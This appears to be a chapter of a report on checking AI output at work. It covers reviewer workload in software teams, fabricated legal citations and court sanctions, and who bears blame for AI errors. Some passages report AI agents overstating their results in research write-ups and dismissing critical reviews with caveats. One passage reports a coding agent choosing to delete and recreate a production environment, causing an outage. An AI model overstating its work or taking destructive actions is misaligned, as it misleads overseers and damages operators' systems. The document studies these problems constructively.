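GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the study describes the exchanges but doesn't measure how often they led someone to a wrong decision. It is reasonable for a system to defend a correct answer, but the consultant can't tell a good defence from a bad one without knowing the answer. A chatbot may also give way to a mistaken objection. If an analyst asked whether one in a hundred was really right for these houses, the AI might give a long, accurate explanation of how engineers calculate river floods. Asking "does this figure include rainwater?" would work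 much better, but only someone who already suspected the problem would ask it.

Questioning a chatbot can still help a validator find out which assumptions it made. The validator then has to test those assumptions against something else, such as a source, a separate calculation or a measurement.

### Specialists review AI research

AI research is hard for specialists to review because a new result has no known correct answer to check it against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written those papers, and were therefore unusually well prepared to review the work, then graded the agent's output as they would a conference submission.

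The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both sets of authors rejected the results, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found that the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled and that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the lack of an effect as a substantive finding. Someone who checked only that the code ran and the paper had all its usual parts could have missed these problems.

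These reviewers had spent months on the same question, so they had in effect completed the second step of a validation long before they saw the AI's answer. Ordinary peer reviewers have not done this work, and Kirgis and colleagues point to experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees assessed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. However, the reviewers in the study were the original authors, who knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also too few to show how often agents fail. Still, a repeat of one task with a different model and software had similar problems, and Kirgis and colleagues describe the papers as unambiguously poor.

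The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, as instructed. Over dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing. In the terms of the 2011 bank guidance, the AI reviewers had some competence but no influence, because nothing required the agents to act on their reviews. A human team has the same problem when it answers a specialist's objection with a footnote.

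In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not been exposed to. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Epoch could detect the overstatement because it had the human method for comparison. A manager with only the write-up would have had to rely on the model's own account of its success. Stronger models have come out since, and two newer ones that had already been exposed to the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

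### When a machine can do the checking

Less depends on a specialist's judgement when a computer can check the result. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have already beaten human experts at tasks with a fixed score, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient. Anyone can run the resulting program and measure it without having to trust the agent's description of its work.

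Validation is strongest in mathematics. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. If a proof passes, a mathematician can know that the conclusion holds without following hundreds of pages of argument. The proof is equally sound whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote it, even if the junior employee who delivers it doesn't understand it.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem that relies on such a subtraction may be correctly proved but not be the one the mathematician intended. Checking the statement and its definitions takes expertise, but is usually far less work than checking the proof.

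Outside mathematics, deciding what to check can be most of the difficulty. Software can pass every test its developers wrote and still apply the wrong business rule, as one of the Brazilian junior developers learned when a client found the error. A measurement can also be correct but meaningless, like the accuracy scores in Ma and colleagues' experiment, where the agent had made up the column it was predicting. A program that checked the insurer's arithmetic would also find nothing wrong with the flood estimate.

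## What happens when AI output exceeds reviewers' time

Validating the flood memo properly might take the hydrologist a morning. That is manageable for one memo, but AI lets the insurer's analysts produce many. Suppose the hydrologist has six hours a day for reviews, enough to check 12 items at 30 minutes each. If AI raises the analysts' output to 40 items a day, the hydrologist can spend nine minutes on each or leave 28 unchecked. Spending 30 minutes on all 40 would take 20 hours, the work of more than three hydrologists.

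If the insurer hires nobody, it can review each item less thoroughly, let items queue, check only a sample or produce less. The table compares these options for one day. It assumes that one item in ten contains a serious error, that a 30-minute review catches 80% of these errors and a nine-minute review catches 40%, and that analysts correct every error the hydrologist finds.

| Response | Items that go out | Errors that go out, on average | The other items |
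|---|---|---|---|
| Thinner review of everything | 40 | 2.4 | None |
| Queue | 12 | 0.2 | 28 wait |
| Random sample of 12 | 40 | 3.0 | None |
| Less output | 12 | 0.2 | Analysts never produce 28 |

Reviewing all 40 items for nine minutes each lets fewer errors through than checking a random sample, as long as the nine-minute check catches more than 24% of the errors. But all 40 items then carry the hydrologist's approval, and a manager can't tell how little time went into it. With a sample, the insurer can at least record which 28 items nobody checked.

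Sampling works better if the insurer knows where an error would cost most. If 12 of the 40 items carry 90% of the money at risk, fully reviewing those 12 removes 72% of the expected loss, compared with 40% for a quick look at everything. A random sample is still useful for estimating how often the analysts are wrong, but it has to be large. If reviewers find no errors in 12 items, the long-run error rate could still be as high as about 22%, at the 95% confidence level. That upper limit falls to about 5% if they find none in 60 items over a week.

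A queue works when the surge is temporary. If 40 items keep arriving every day, 140 will be waiting after a five-day week, which is almost 12 days of work for the hydrologist. Sooner or later someone will skim the backlog, skip part of it or ask the analysts to stop sending items.

### Software is the best-documented case

Software teams leave unusually good records of their reviews. A developer proposes a change as a pull request, a colleague comments on it or approves it, and someone merges it into the shared code. The records show who took each step and when, but not how carefully anyone read the change.

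Early evidence suggested that experienced people absorb the extra work. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects between July 2020 and July 2022. Halfway through that period, GitHub released a limited preview of Copilot, a code-suggestion tool that officially supported only five programming languages. The study compared contributors working in those languages with contributors working in others. After the release, the most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer code changes of their own, while less active contributors produced more.

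The increase in reviews is only weakly significant, and the researchers could not see who used Copilot. A 6.5% rise in reviews also seems too small to explain a 19% fall in coding, unless each review took much longer. Still, reviewers' time can clearly run out. Xu and colleagues mention cURL, an open-source program for transferring data. In January 2026, the project stopped paying outsiders to report security flaws. It wanted fewer reports because AI-generated ones had taken up its reviewers' attention without giving them anything to fix.

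*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

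| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

These percentages don't show how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests before the target, the company later had 310. The number with human comments rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more substantive reviewing than before. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

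The company mostly combined lighter human review with automated review, but it also had some queuing. Pull requests it labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

One junior engineer told Feng and colleagues that juniors now submit a lot of code and seniors "have to trust that you tested". Feng and colleagues propose that juniors submit their most important prompts along with the code, so that a senior can see how they reached the result. But this gives the senior more to read. The seniors who tried it in the study had 12 minutes for each junior's code, prompts and written summary. At that rate, 40 submissions would take eight hours.

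### Did more errors get through?

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Bug fixes did not follow AI-authored changes more often than new features did. These coarse measures miss outages and code that works today but will be hard to change later.

The automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people used to catch. Or human review may never have caught many, since reviewers were already approving about half of all pull requests without comment. The defects may also take longer to appear. The data can't separate these explanations. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools.

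Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, published less encouraging figures in 2025. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), the company's data on more than 10,000 developers showed that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91% and bug counts by 9%. Bugs still increased much less than pull requests. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ from others in ways that affect their bug counts.

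Human review of AI output has become more common in at least one setting. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined public projects on GitHub, where AI agents now write entire pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests that people wrote.

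But the reviewer was often the person who had asked the agent for the code. That person was the only one to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code got more independent review than human code if this person counted as an independent reviewer, and less if they didn't. When assigning ownership, it makes more sense to count them as the producer. Reading the output is part of a producer's job, and someone who misunderstood the problem when writing the prompt may well misunderstand it again when reading the answer.

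### Who reviews code at AI companies

AI companies have especially large volumes of AI-written code to review, and their published practices differ. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, Google says that human developers review this AI-written code. It is unclear from that statement how thorough the reviews are, and at the software company in the previous study, a review could consist of approval without comment.

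Anthropic uses AI to review code and leaves approval to people. In March 2026 it said that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that many pull requests were getting "skims rather than deep reads". *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduces a tool that has several AI agents look for bugs in each pull request. Anthropic runs the tool on nearly all its own pull requests, and says the share that get substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. In one case the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said they would not have caught it alone.

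This is a product announcement, and the 54% doesn't separate the agents' comments from people's. Anthropic also reports that engineers mark less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, which is evidence of few false alarms but doesn't show how many bugs the tool misses.

People have had to approve much more code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Unless engineers also spend about eight times as long on reviews, each line gets less human attention than before.

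One team at OpenAI made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the company's Codex agent wrote all the code for an internal product, about a million lines. Three engineers, later seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months. Agents do almost all the reviewing and often merge their own work, while people set priorities and check whether the product behaves as they want. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor AI code, but they now leave most of that work to agents.

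Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He says the approach would be irresponsible for a team with low output, and that others shouldn't assume it will work for them without similar investment. The approach also depends on being able to undo mistakes. A team can often fix a bug in an internal product the same day, but an insurer that has sold a year of flood cover at half price can't simply raise the premium when it finds the error.

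### Amazon in December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, had a problem with Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Kiro's chosen solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said the engineers had not intervened.

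AWS blamed user error. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it differently. AWS said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that it received no customer inquiries about it. The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving AI, but AWS says it did not happen in its division.

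The accounts of the Cost Explorer interruption are largely compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive solution but needs permission to carry it out. AWS has since introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. The Stack points out that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. Still, the rule directs reviewers' time to changes that can do immediate damage.

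### Amazon in March 2026

The March outages affected Amazon's shopping site and app, not AWS. Some customers could not check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 users reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report on an email from senior vice president Dave Treadwell. According to the report, Treadwell planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

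*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that a document for an internal meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone had deleted the reference before the meeting. It also cites a CNBC report that Treadwell intended to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

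Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved such a tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the real cause was that its systems let a user error have a wider impact than they should have.

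Both accounts could be right if Treadwell proposed the sign-off and Amazon never adopted it, but Amazon didn't say in its statement that this happened.

Such a rule would take a lot of senior engineers' time. If eight juniors each made three AI-assisted changes a day and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would fill one senior engineer's eight-hour day. The rule also might not have applied to the wiki incident, because an engineer who reads an AI tool's advice and then makes the change by hand may not think of it as AI-assisted. A senior engineer could have caught the mistake only by asking where the advice came from and checking whether the page was current.

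### Who will review the work in ten years?

Organisations could have even less review capacity if they train fewer juniors. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, interviewed six senior software engineers in South Korea and eight students or recent graduates who hoped to become engineers. The seniors said they could use AI to do much of the routine coding and debugging they once gave to juniors. One start-up founder had let many junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and noticed "no impact whatsoever". He asked what a junior could do better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won (about $70) a month.

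The same founder asked who would become the next senior, and said nobody had a solution. He had learned the trade by doing the kind of routine work he now gives to AI. His two observations are consistent because the harm comes later. If it takes six years to train a competent reviewer, a company that stopped hiring juniors in 2026 would not miss its first new reviewer until 2032. It may also hope to hire people trained by other companies, which can't work if every company does the same.

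Some of the students worried that they were not learning to recognise mistakes. One said of working with AI, "I've only seen the good examples". Another got the same grade in two similar courses but felt he had learned much more in the one where he did not rely on ChatGPT. Reviewers need this skill to find errors in plausible answers. Less thorough review may also make it harder to learn at work, because juniors learn from the comments that seniors write on their code.

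The interviews are weak evidence of a coming shortage. Yu and Moon found their 14 participants through personal and professional networks, and say the sample can't show how common these experiences are. The junior participants had not started their careers, so they could describe university and internships but not how AI had changed a junior engineer's job over time. South Korea has also adopted AI unusually fast, and its large technology companies had largely stopped recruiting graduates in groups. One senior engineer at a large company disagreed with the others and said juniors there did much the same work as before, with AI added.

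It is also unclear how much AI has contributed to the fall in junior hiring. Yu and Moon note that employment conditions in entry-level jobs exposed to AI began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The demand for human reviewers may fall if AI systems become good enough at checking one another's work, but an employer that stops training people now is relying on that happening before its current specialists leave.

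Some employers still design work for learning. One senior engineer's team starts newcomers with a change as small as adding a missing full stop, which they have to take through the entire review and release process. They then get larger tasks without instructions, and eventually have to find a problem themselves. Yu and Moon compare this with aviation, where the US regulator urges airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand, and with nuclear power, where operators must train regularly on simulators. Seniors still have to review juniors' practice tasks, so the employer has to give up some of its scarce review time now to have more reviewers later.

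## How responsibility is divided after an error

Courts provide the most detailed public record of how responsibility is divided when an error gets past every reviewer. When a judge finds invented citations in a brief, the lawyers involved often have to explain under oath who used AI, who read the draft and who signed it.

### Who did what in five cases

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming considered a motion that cited nine cases, eight of them fictitious. The lawyer who drafted it had asked his firm's in-house AI tool to "add more case law". His supervisor and the local counsel (a lawyer licensed in the state who sponsors out-of-state colleagues) also appeared as signatories, although neither had read the motion. The judge thought a quick look would have raised doubts, because the fictitious citations had no page references and gave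 only a year instead of the usual full date.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute, two firms represented the same client. According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), a lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to write an outline for a brief and emailed it to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates. The associate wrote the brief from it. He checked the cases he had found himself but not those in the outline, because he had once worked at Ellis George and assumed the firm had checked them. The partner "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that someone would check the citations before filing. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong.

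K&L Gates blocks lawyers from using legal AI tools until they have trained on them, and neither of the two lawyers involved had access. This control made no difference because the AI material arrived by email from another firm.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama examined two motions the firm Butler Snow had filed in a prisoner's lawsuit. William Cranford drafted both and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without looking them up, and five were false. Cranford corrected the grammar, signed the motions and filed them. He told the judge that he did not usually check citations his supervisors had added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not read one motion and skimmed the other, but allowed his name on both.

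The High Court in London heard two cases together in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). In *Ayinde*, a very junior barrister cited five fictitious cases in a housing claim. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or invented the cases deliberately. In *Al-Haroun*, the client researched the law with AI, and his solicitor filed the results without checking them. Eighteen of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on a client for legal research.

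| Case | Who used AI | Who else knew | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth* | The drafter | Neither co-signer | Drafter: $3,000 and removal from the case. Supervisor and local counsel: $1,000 each |
| *Lacey* | A lawyer at the first firm | Nobody at the second firm | The two firms: $31,100 between them. No individual penalties |
| *Johnson* | Reeves, a partner | Neither Cranford nor Lunsford | All three: public reprimand, removal from the case and referral to licensing bodies |
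| *Ayinde* | Probably the barrister | Unclear | Barrister and the law centre that instructed her: £2,000 each. Barrister and solicitor: referral to regulators |
| *Al-Haroun* | The client | Not the solicitor | Solicitor: referral to his regulator |

In *Lacey* and *Johnson*, subordinates trusted material from more senior lawyers. A firm that checked only its junior staff's use of AI would have missed both errors.

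### What moves the penalty

The person who used the AI tool usually receives the heaviest penalty. The Wyoming court fined the drafter three times as much as each co-signer. In a Kansas patent case, the lawyer who took responsibility for the brief had to pay $5,000 and lost his admission to the court, while two co-signers had to pay $3,000 each, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026) reports a total of $12,000 for four lawyers, which leaves $1,000 for the fourth.

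Judge Anna Manasco made no such distinction in *Johnson*. She found that Reeves had ignored repeated warnings, that Cranford could have exposed the problem with a spot check, and that Lunsford had neither checked the citations nor asked anyone else to. She thought fines were too weak because lawyers kept citing invented cases despite them. She also required the three to send her order to their clients, the opposing lawyers and the judge in all their pending cases.

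Equal penalties make sense if deterrence is the aim and each person alone could have stopped the error. But they treat a lawyer who put false material into a motion the same as one who trusted a colleague. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach* argues for a more calibrated approach. Judges are not simply becoming harsher. *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance* (Konnath, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an Indiana judge rejected a recommended $7,500 sanction and imposed $2,000, citing recent guidance from the appeals court.

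A signature can make someone answerable for work they have not read, but only if they allowed others to use their name. Manasco released Lynette Potter, whose name Cranford had put on a motion by mistake, and Daniel Chism, an associate who had received drafts by email but had not worked on them. Chism's name was on one motion, but nothing suggested he had agreed to that. The insurer's hydrologist was in a similar position to Chism, and by this reasoning would not be responsible for the flood estimate just because the analyst had copied them on an email.

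Courts disagree about the responsibility of local counsel, who may see a brief only when it is nearly due. In the Wyoming case, local counsel had to pay $1,000. In Pennsylvania, the lawyer whose credentials were used to file the brief had joined the case late, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that he had to share his firm's new AI policy with a lawyers' group, and that the other lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity. In the Delaware ruling of November 2026, a federal magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. Law360 reports that the local counsel said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

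The Delaware result seems fair to a local lawyer who had little time and did not use that as an excuse. But if courts are regularly lenient when briefs arrive late, local lawyers have less reason to insist on seeing them earlier. They could also refuse to sign such a brief.

Admitting an error helps, especially when it is done quickly. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon firm that satisfied the court by promptly admitting to two fake citations and taking remedial steps. Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026) reports that a California judge declined to punish a lawyer for a fake case citation after she promptly corrected her brief and described her firm's new precautions.

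A partial correction can be worse than the first mistake. In *Lacey*, the retired judge overseeing the dispute emailed the lawyers about two citations he could not confirm. They removed those two but resubmitted the brief with about half a dozen other AI errors and a note that did not mention AI. He considered this perhaps the most egregious part of their conduct. He spared the individual lawyers because they later admitted everything sincerely.

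Something similar happened in Delaware's Court of Chancery, in a different case from the November ruling. Opponents told a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger that his brief contained fabricated quotations. He filed a corrected version the next day, but he had only removed the quotation marks and left the false descriptions of the cases (Will, 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*). He also complained that the other side should have talked to him before telling the court.

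It is hard to tell how much candour reduces a sanction, because the cases also differ in the number of false citations, the rules that applied and the judge. The partner in *Leiske* eventually had to pay $2,500, less than the Wyoming drafter paid, even though the judge had praised the drafter's honesty. In the rulings that Manasco surveyed, lawyers who at first defended fictitious cases had to pay $1,500 to $5,000, and most who admitted the problem promptly paid $500 to $3,000.

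### When precautions protect the firm

Under Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, but several firms have avoided responsibility because of their precautions. The Wyoming judge chose not to pursue Morgan & Morgan, which had trained staff not to use its AI tool the way the drafter did. Rule 11 did not cover the motions in *Johnson*, so Manasco asked whether Butler Snow itself had acted in bad faith. She found that it had acted reasonably. Its policy required written permission to use AI for research, and after the error it paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in old filings.

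In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa reports that the partner in *Leiske* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of the tool he used. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed without verifying the authorities himself. The firm avoided a penalty because it had a policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

Excusing firms that take certain precautions gives them a reason to take those precautions, but perhaps no others. Suppose invented citations would cause $200,000 of harm a year. Training costs $20,000 and reduces the harm to $150,000. Checking every citation before filing costs another $60,000 and reduces the harm to $30,000.

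| What the firm does | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Firm's cost if it pays for all harm | Firm's cost if training excuses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Training | $20,000 | $150,000 | $170,000 | $20,000 |
| Training and checks | $80,000 | $30,000 | $110,000 | $80,000 |

A firm that pays for all the harm does best to use both training and checks. If training its staff is enough to excuse it, the firm does best to stop there, even though the checks would prevent harm worth twice their cost. Real firms also worry about losing clients, and Butler Snow promised to introduce pre-filing checks even though the court had not fined it. Still, a court or regulator could include such checks among the precautions it expects before excusing a firm.

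### Deloitte refunds part of its fee

An organisation's client can often ignore which employee was at fault. Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps enforce welfare recipients' obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte supplied a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a GPT-4o tool, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

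The department had a contract with Deloitte, so it did not need to know who had used the tool or approved the report and could leave Deloitte to deal with its own staff. But a refund depends on the price of the work, however much harm the work causes. If false advice had led the government to stop people's benefits wrongly, a partial refund would not have covered their losses. The department had accepted and published the report without noticing the errors, so it also needed to examine its own review.

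Clients can also lose when their advisers are at fault. The order in *Lacey* describes the client as "clearly not at fault". She did not have to pay any of the $31,100, but she lost the chance to obtain the documents her lawyers had requested.

### Who should answer first?

Blame for an error doesn't have to be divided into shares that add up to a fixed total, as a debt to a customer does. In *Lacey*, the error reached the court only because everyone who handled the brief failed to look up the cases. Each could truthfully say that someone else could have stopped it, but that doesn't reduce their own blame. The person with "primary responsibility" is therefore best understood as the one to approach first, which doesn't excuse the others.

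In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For AI errors, the main candidates are the person who used the tool, the person who signed the work, their employer and the company that supplied the AI.

The user is a strong candidate for primary responsibility when the error is a fictitious court case. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two, and the user may be the only person who knows that a chatbot supplied it. The flood analyst could not have found the error so easily, but could have written "this figure came from a chatbot and no hydrologist has checked it" with almost no effort. It is reasonable to hold users responsible for disclosing where material came from, and for its content when they are competent to judge it. Punishing them for every error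 would give them more reason to hide their use of AI.

Holding the signer responsible first has the advantage that everyone knows who signed. The signer can also refuse to sign, and is more likely to ask where the content came from if they expect to answer for it. This works well for lawyers, who know how to check a case. The insurance manager couldn't have corrected the flood estimate but could have held the memo until the hydrologist had reviewed it. The rule could fail if the manager had 40 such memos a day and no power to delay any of them. Then the threat of blame would do little except make the manager anxious or unwilling to sign anything.

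The employer decides how much work each person has, which tools they use and whether a specialist has time to check. It also benefits when AI makes the work cheaper. At the insurer, only the company could have made validation part of the hydrologist's job, so it is the strongest candidate for primary responsibility for the flood estimate. Making the employer pay would also compensate customers more reliably than pursuing an analyst. But individuals may take less care if the company always pays, so the company needs some way to deal with an employee who hides a known problem.

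The AI supplier can reduce errors for thousands of customers at once. It could, for example, have its system confirm that each case exists in a legal database before citing it. Courts in the cases above penalised lawyers and their firms, not the makers of the AI. In *Wadsworth*, however, Morgan & Morgan had launched the tool itself, so it was close to being both employer and supplier. After the error, it required users to acknowledge a notice saying they must verify the output. A tool that cited only cases it had found in a database would have made this error much harder to commit.

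A supplier is less able to prevent the flood error. The AI gave a reasonable figure for river flooding, and the supplier had no way of knowing that the insurer's policies also covered rainwater. The system could have asked what "flood" meant, but it can't ask about every ambiguity without becoming tiresome to use. Suppliers should be responsible for defects they can find and fix, and for false claims about what their products can do. If they had to pay for every mistaken business decision, they would probably raise prices or refuse risky uses, and customers would have less reason to check the AI's answers.

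Courts are also beginning to hold opposing lawyers responsible. Currier (2026), in *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, quotes an ABA Journal article saying that courts have admonished lawyers for failing to spot and report fake citations in their opponents' filings. This may catch more errors, but it makes clients pay for checking the other side's work.

### Blame without control

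The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect a technological system's reputation by absorbing the moral and legal blame.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, had to take over with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that explaining the crash as pilot error leaves out how automation had reduced their practice and then returned control to them at a very difficult moment.

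An office can create a crumple zone by requiring a human signature on work that nobody has time to read. If a manager must approve 40 AI-assisted reports a day and the company punishes any delay, the manager is likely to be blamed for errors they had no realistic chance of finding. A useful test of responsibility is whether the person had the time, information and power to change the result.

Most of the lawyers in the court cases do not fit Elish's description, because they could have looked up the citations and chose not to. The Delaware local counsel comes closer, because he received the filing so late. At West Midlands Police, senior officers are under investigation as well as the staff member.

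Elish developed the concept from a few well-known accidents, so her work doesn't show how often people are blamed unfairly. People can also use the idea too easily as an excuse, since someone with little control over an AI system may still have full control over whether to send its output to a client.

### Too many people to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody may be responsible for the actions of a machine that keeps learning. On the traditional view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. A learning machine may follow rules that its maker did not write and its operator cannot predict. Matthias concluded that neither person has enough control to deserve the blame, and the machine cannot be blamed either. Society must then stop using such machines or accept a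 gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

This argument has some force for language models, but people can be responsible for relying on a machine's output even when they couldn't have foreseen it. Nobody at OpenAI or Butler Snow could have predicted that ChatGPT would invent a case called *Wilson v. Jackson*. However, the firm had warned that AI could produce convincing but inaccurate material, and Reeves could have searched for the case before using it.

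Several people could usually be blamed for a workplace error, which is Thompson's problem of many hands, though from outside it may look as if no one is responsible. The remedy is to decide in advance what each person has to check.

There could still be a responsibility gap if an AI agent acted before anyone could review the action, or made an error that the best available specialist could not have found, because it might then be unfair to blame an individual. The organisation could still have to compensate the people harmed, because it chose to use the system. Matthias's argument is therefore a stronger objection to blaming individuals than to requiring organisations to pay compensation.

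### When a junior followed instructions

The false citations in Cranford's motions came from one of his supervisors, but Manasco did not excuse him. He had signed the motions and knew how to check a case. He could have looked up the citations privately in a few minutes, without the awkwardness of questioning a partner's judgement. The associate in *Lacey* also accepted that trusting the outline was "no excuse", although the court imposed no penalty on him.

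In *Ayinde*, the High Court considered that the barrister's conduct could justify proceedings for contempt of court, which can lead to prison. It decided not to begin them, partly because she was extremely junior and appeared to be working beyond her competence. It still referred her to her regulator, and said that questions remained about who had supervised her and given her the work.

Lawyers have professional duties that most employees don't, so an ordinary company should excuse juniors more readily. Consider four versions of the flood estimate:

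- The analyst tells the manager that the figure came from a chatbot and that no hydrologist has checked it. The manager sends it to the committee anyway. The analyst should be excused, because the manager knew about the risk and had the authority to accept it.
- The analyst says nothing about the chatbot. The analyst should answer for hiding the source but not for failing to understand hydrology, which the company knew the analyst had never studied.
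- The analyst discloses the source, and the manager orders them to delete the warning. Most of the blame belongs to the manager. The analyst may still have a duty to tell someone else, especially if people could get hurt.
- The analyst knows that the figure leaves out rainwater and sends it without saying so. An instruction to finish by Friday is no excuse.

An employer that told staff to use AI and gave them no time to check its output has a weak case against a junior who did as they were told. But that instruction excuses only the decision to use AI, and juniors are still responsible if they invent a source, ignore an obvious warning or falsely claim to have checked the work.

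Excusing the analyst in the first version also gives juniors a reason to tell their managers what they don't know while there is still time to ask a hydrologist, because disclosure would protect them.

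## How to draw up an authority map

An employer can settle many of these arguments before anything goes wrong by drawing up an authority map, the written record of who does what with each kind of AI-derived conclusion. This takes eight steps:

1. List the decisions that rest on AI output.
2. Grade each one by how much harm an error would do and how easily someone could detect it.
3. Name a person and a deputy for each role.
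4. Write down what each of them certifies.
5. Set limits on their authority.
6. Require people to disclose their use of AI.
7. Give the validator a right to stop release.
8. State what happens when no validator is available.

### Which decisions need a specialist

The list should consist of decisions, not AI tools, because staff may use the same tool, such as ChatGPT, for both the flood estimate and an invitation to the office party. It is easier to start with actions that commit the company, such as setting prices, making payments and signing contracts, and ask which of them now rely on AI output. Managers won't know all the answers, because many staff hide their AI use, so whoever draws up the list should ask the people who do the work and promise not to punish them for what they admit.

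The two grades determine who has to check.

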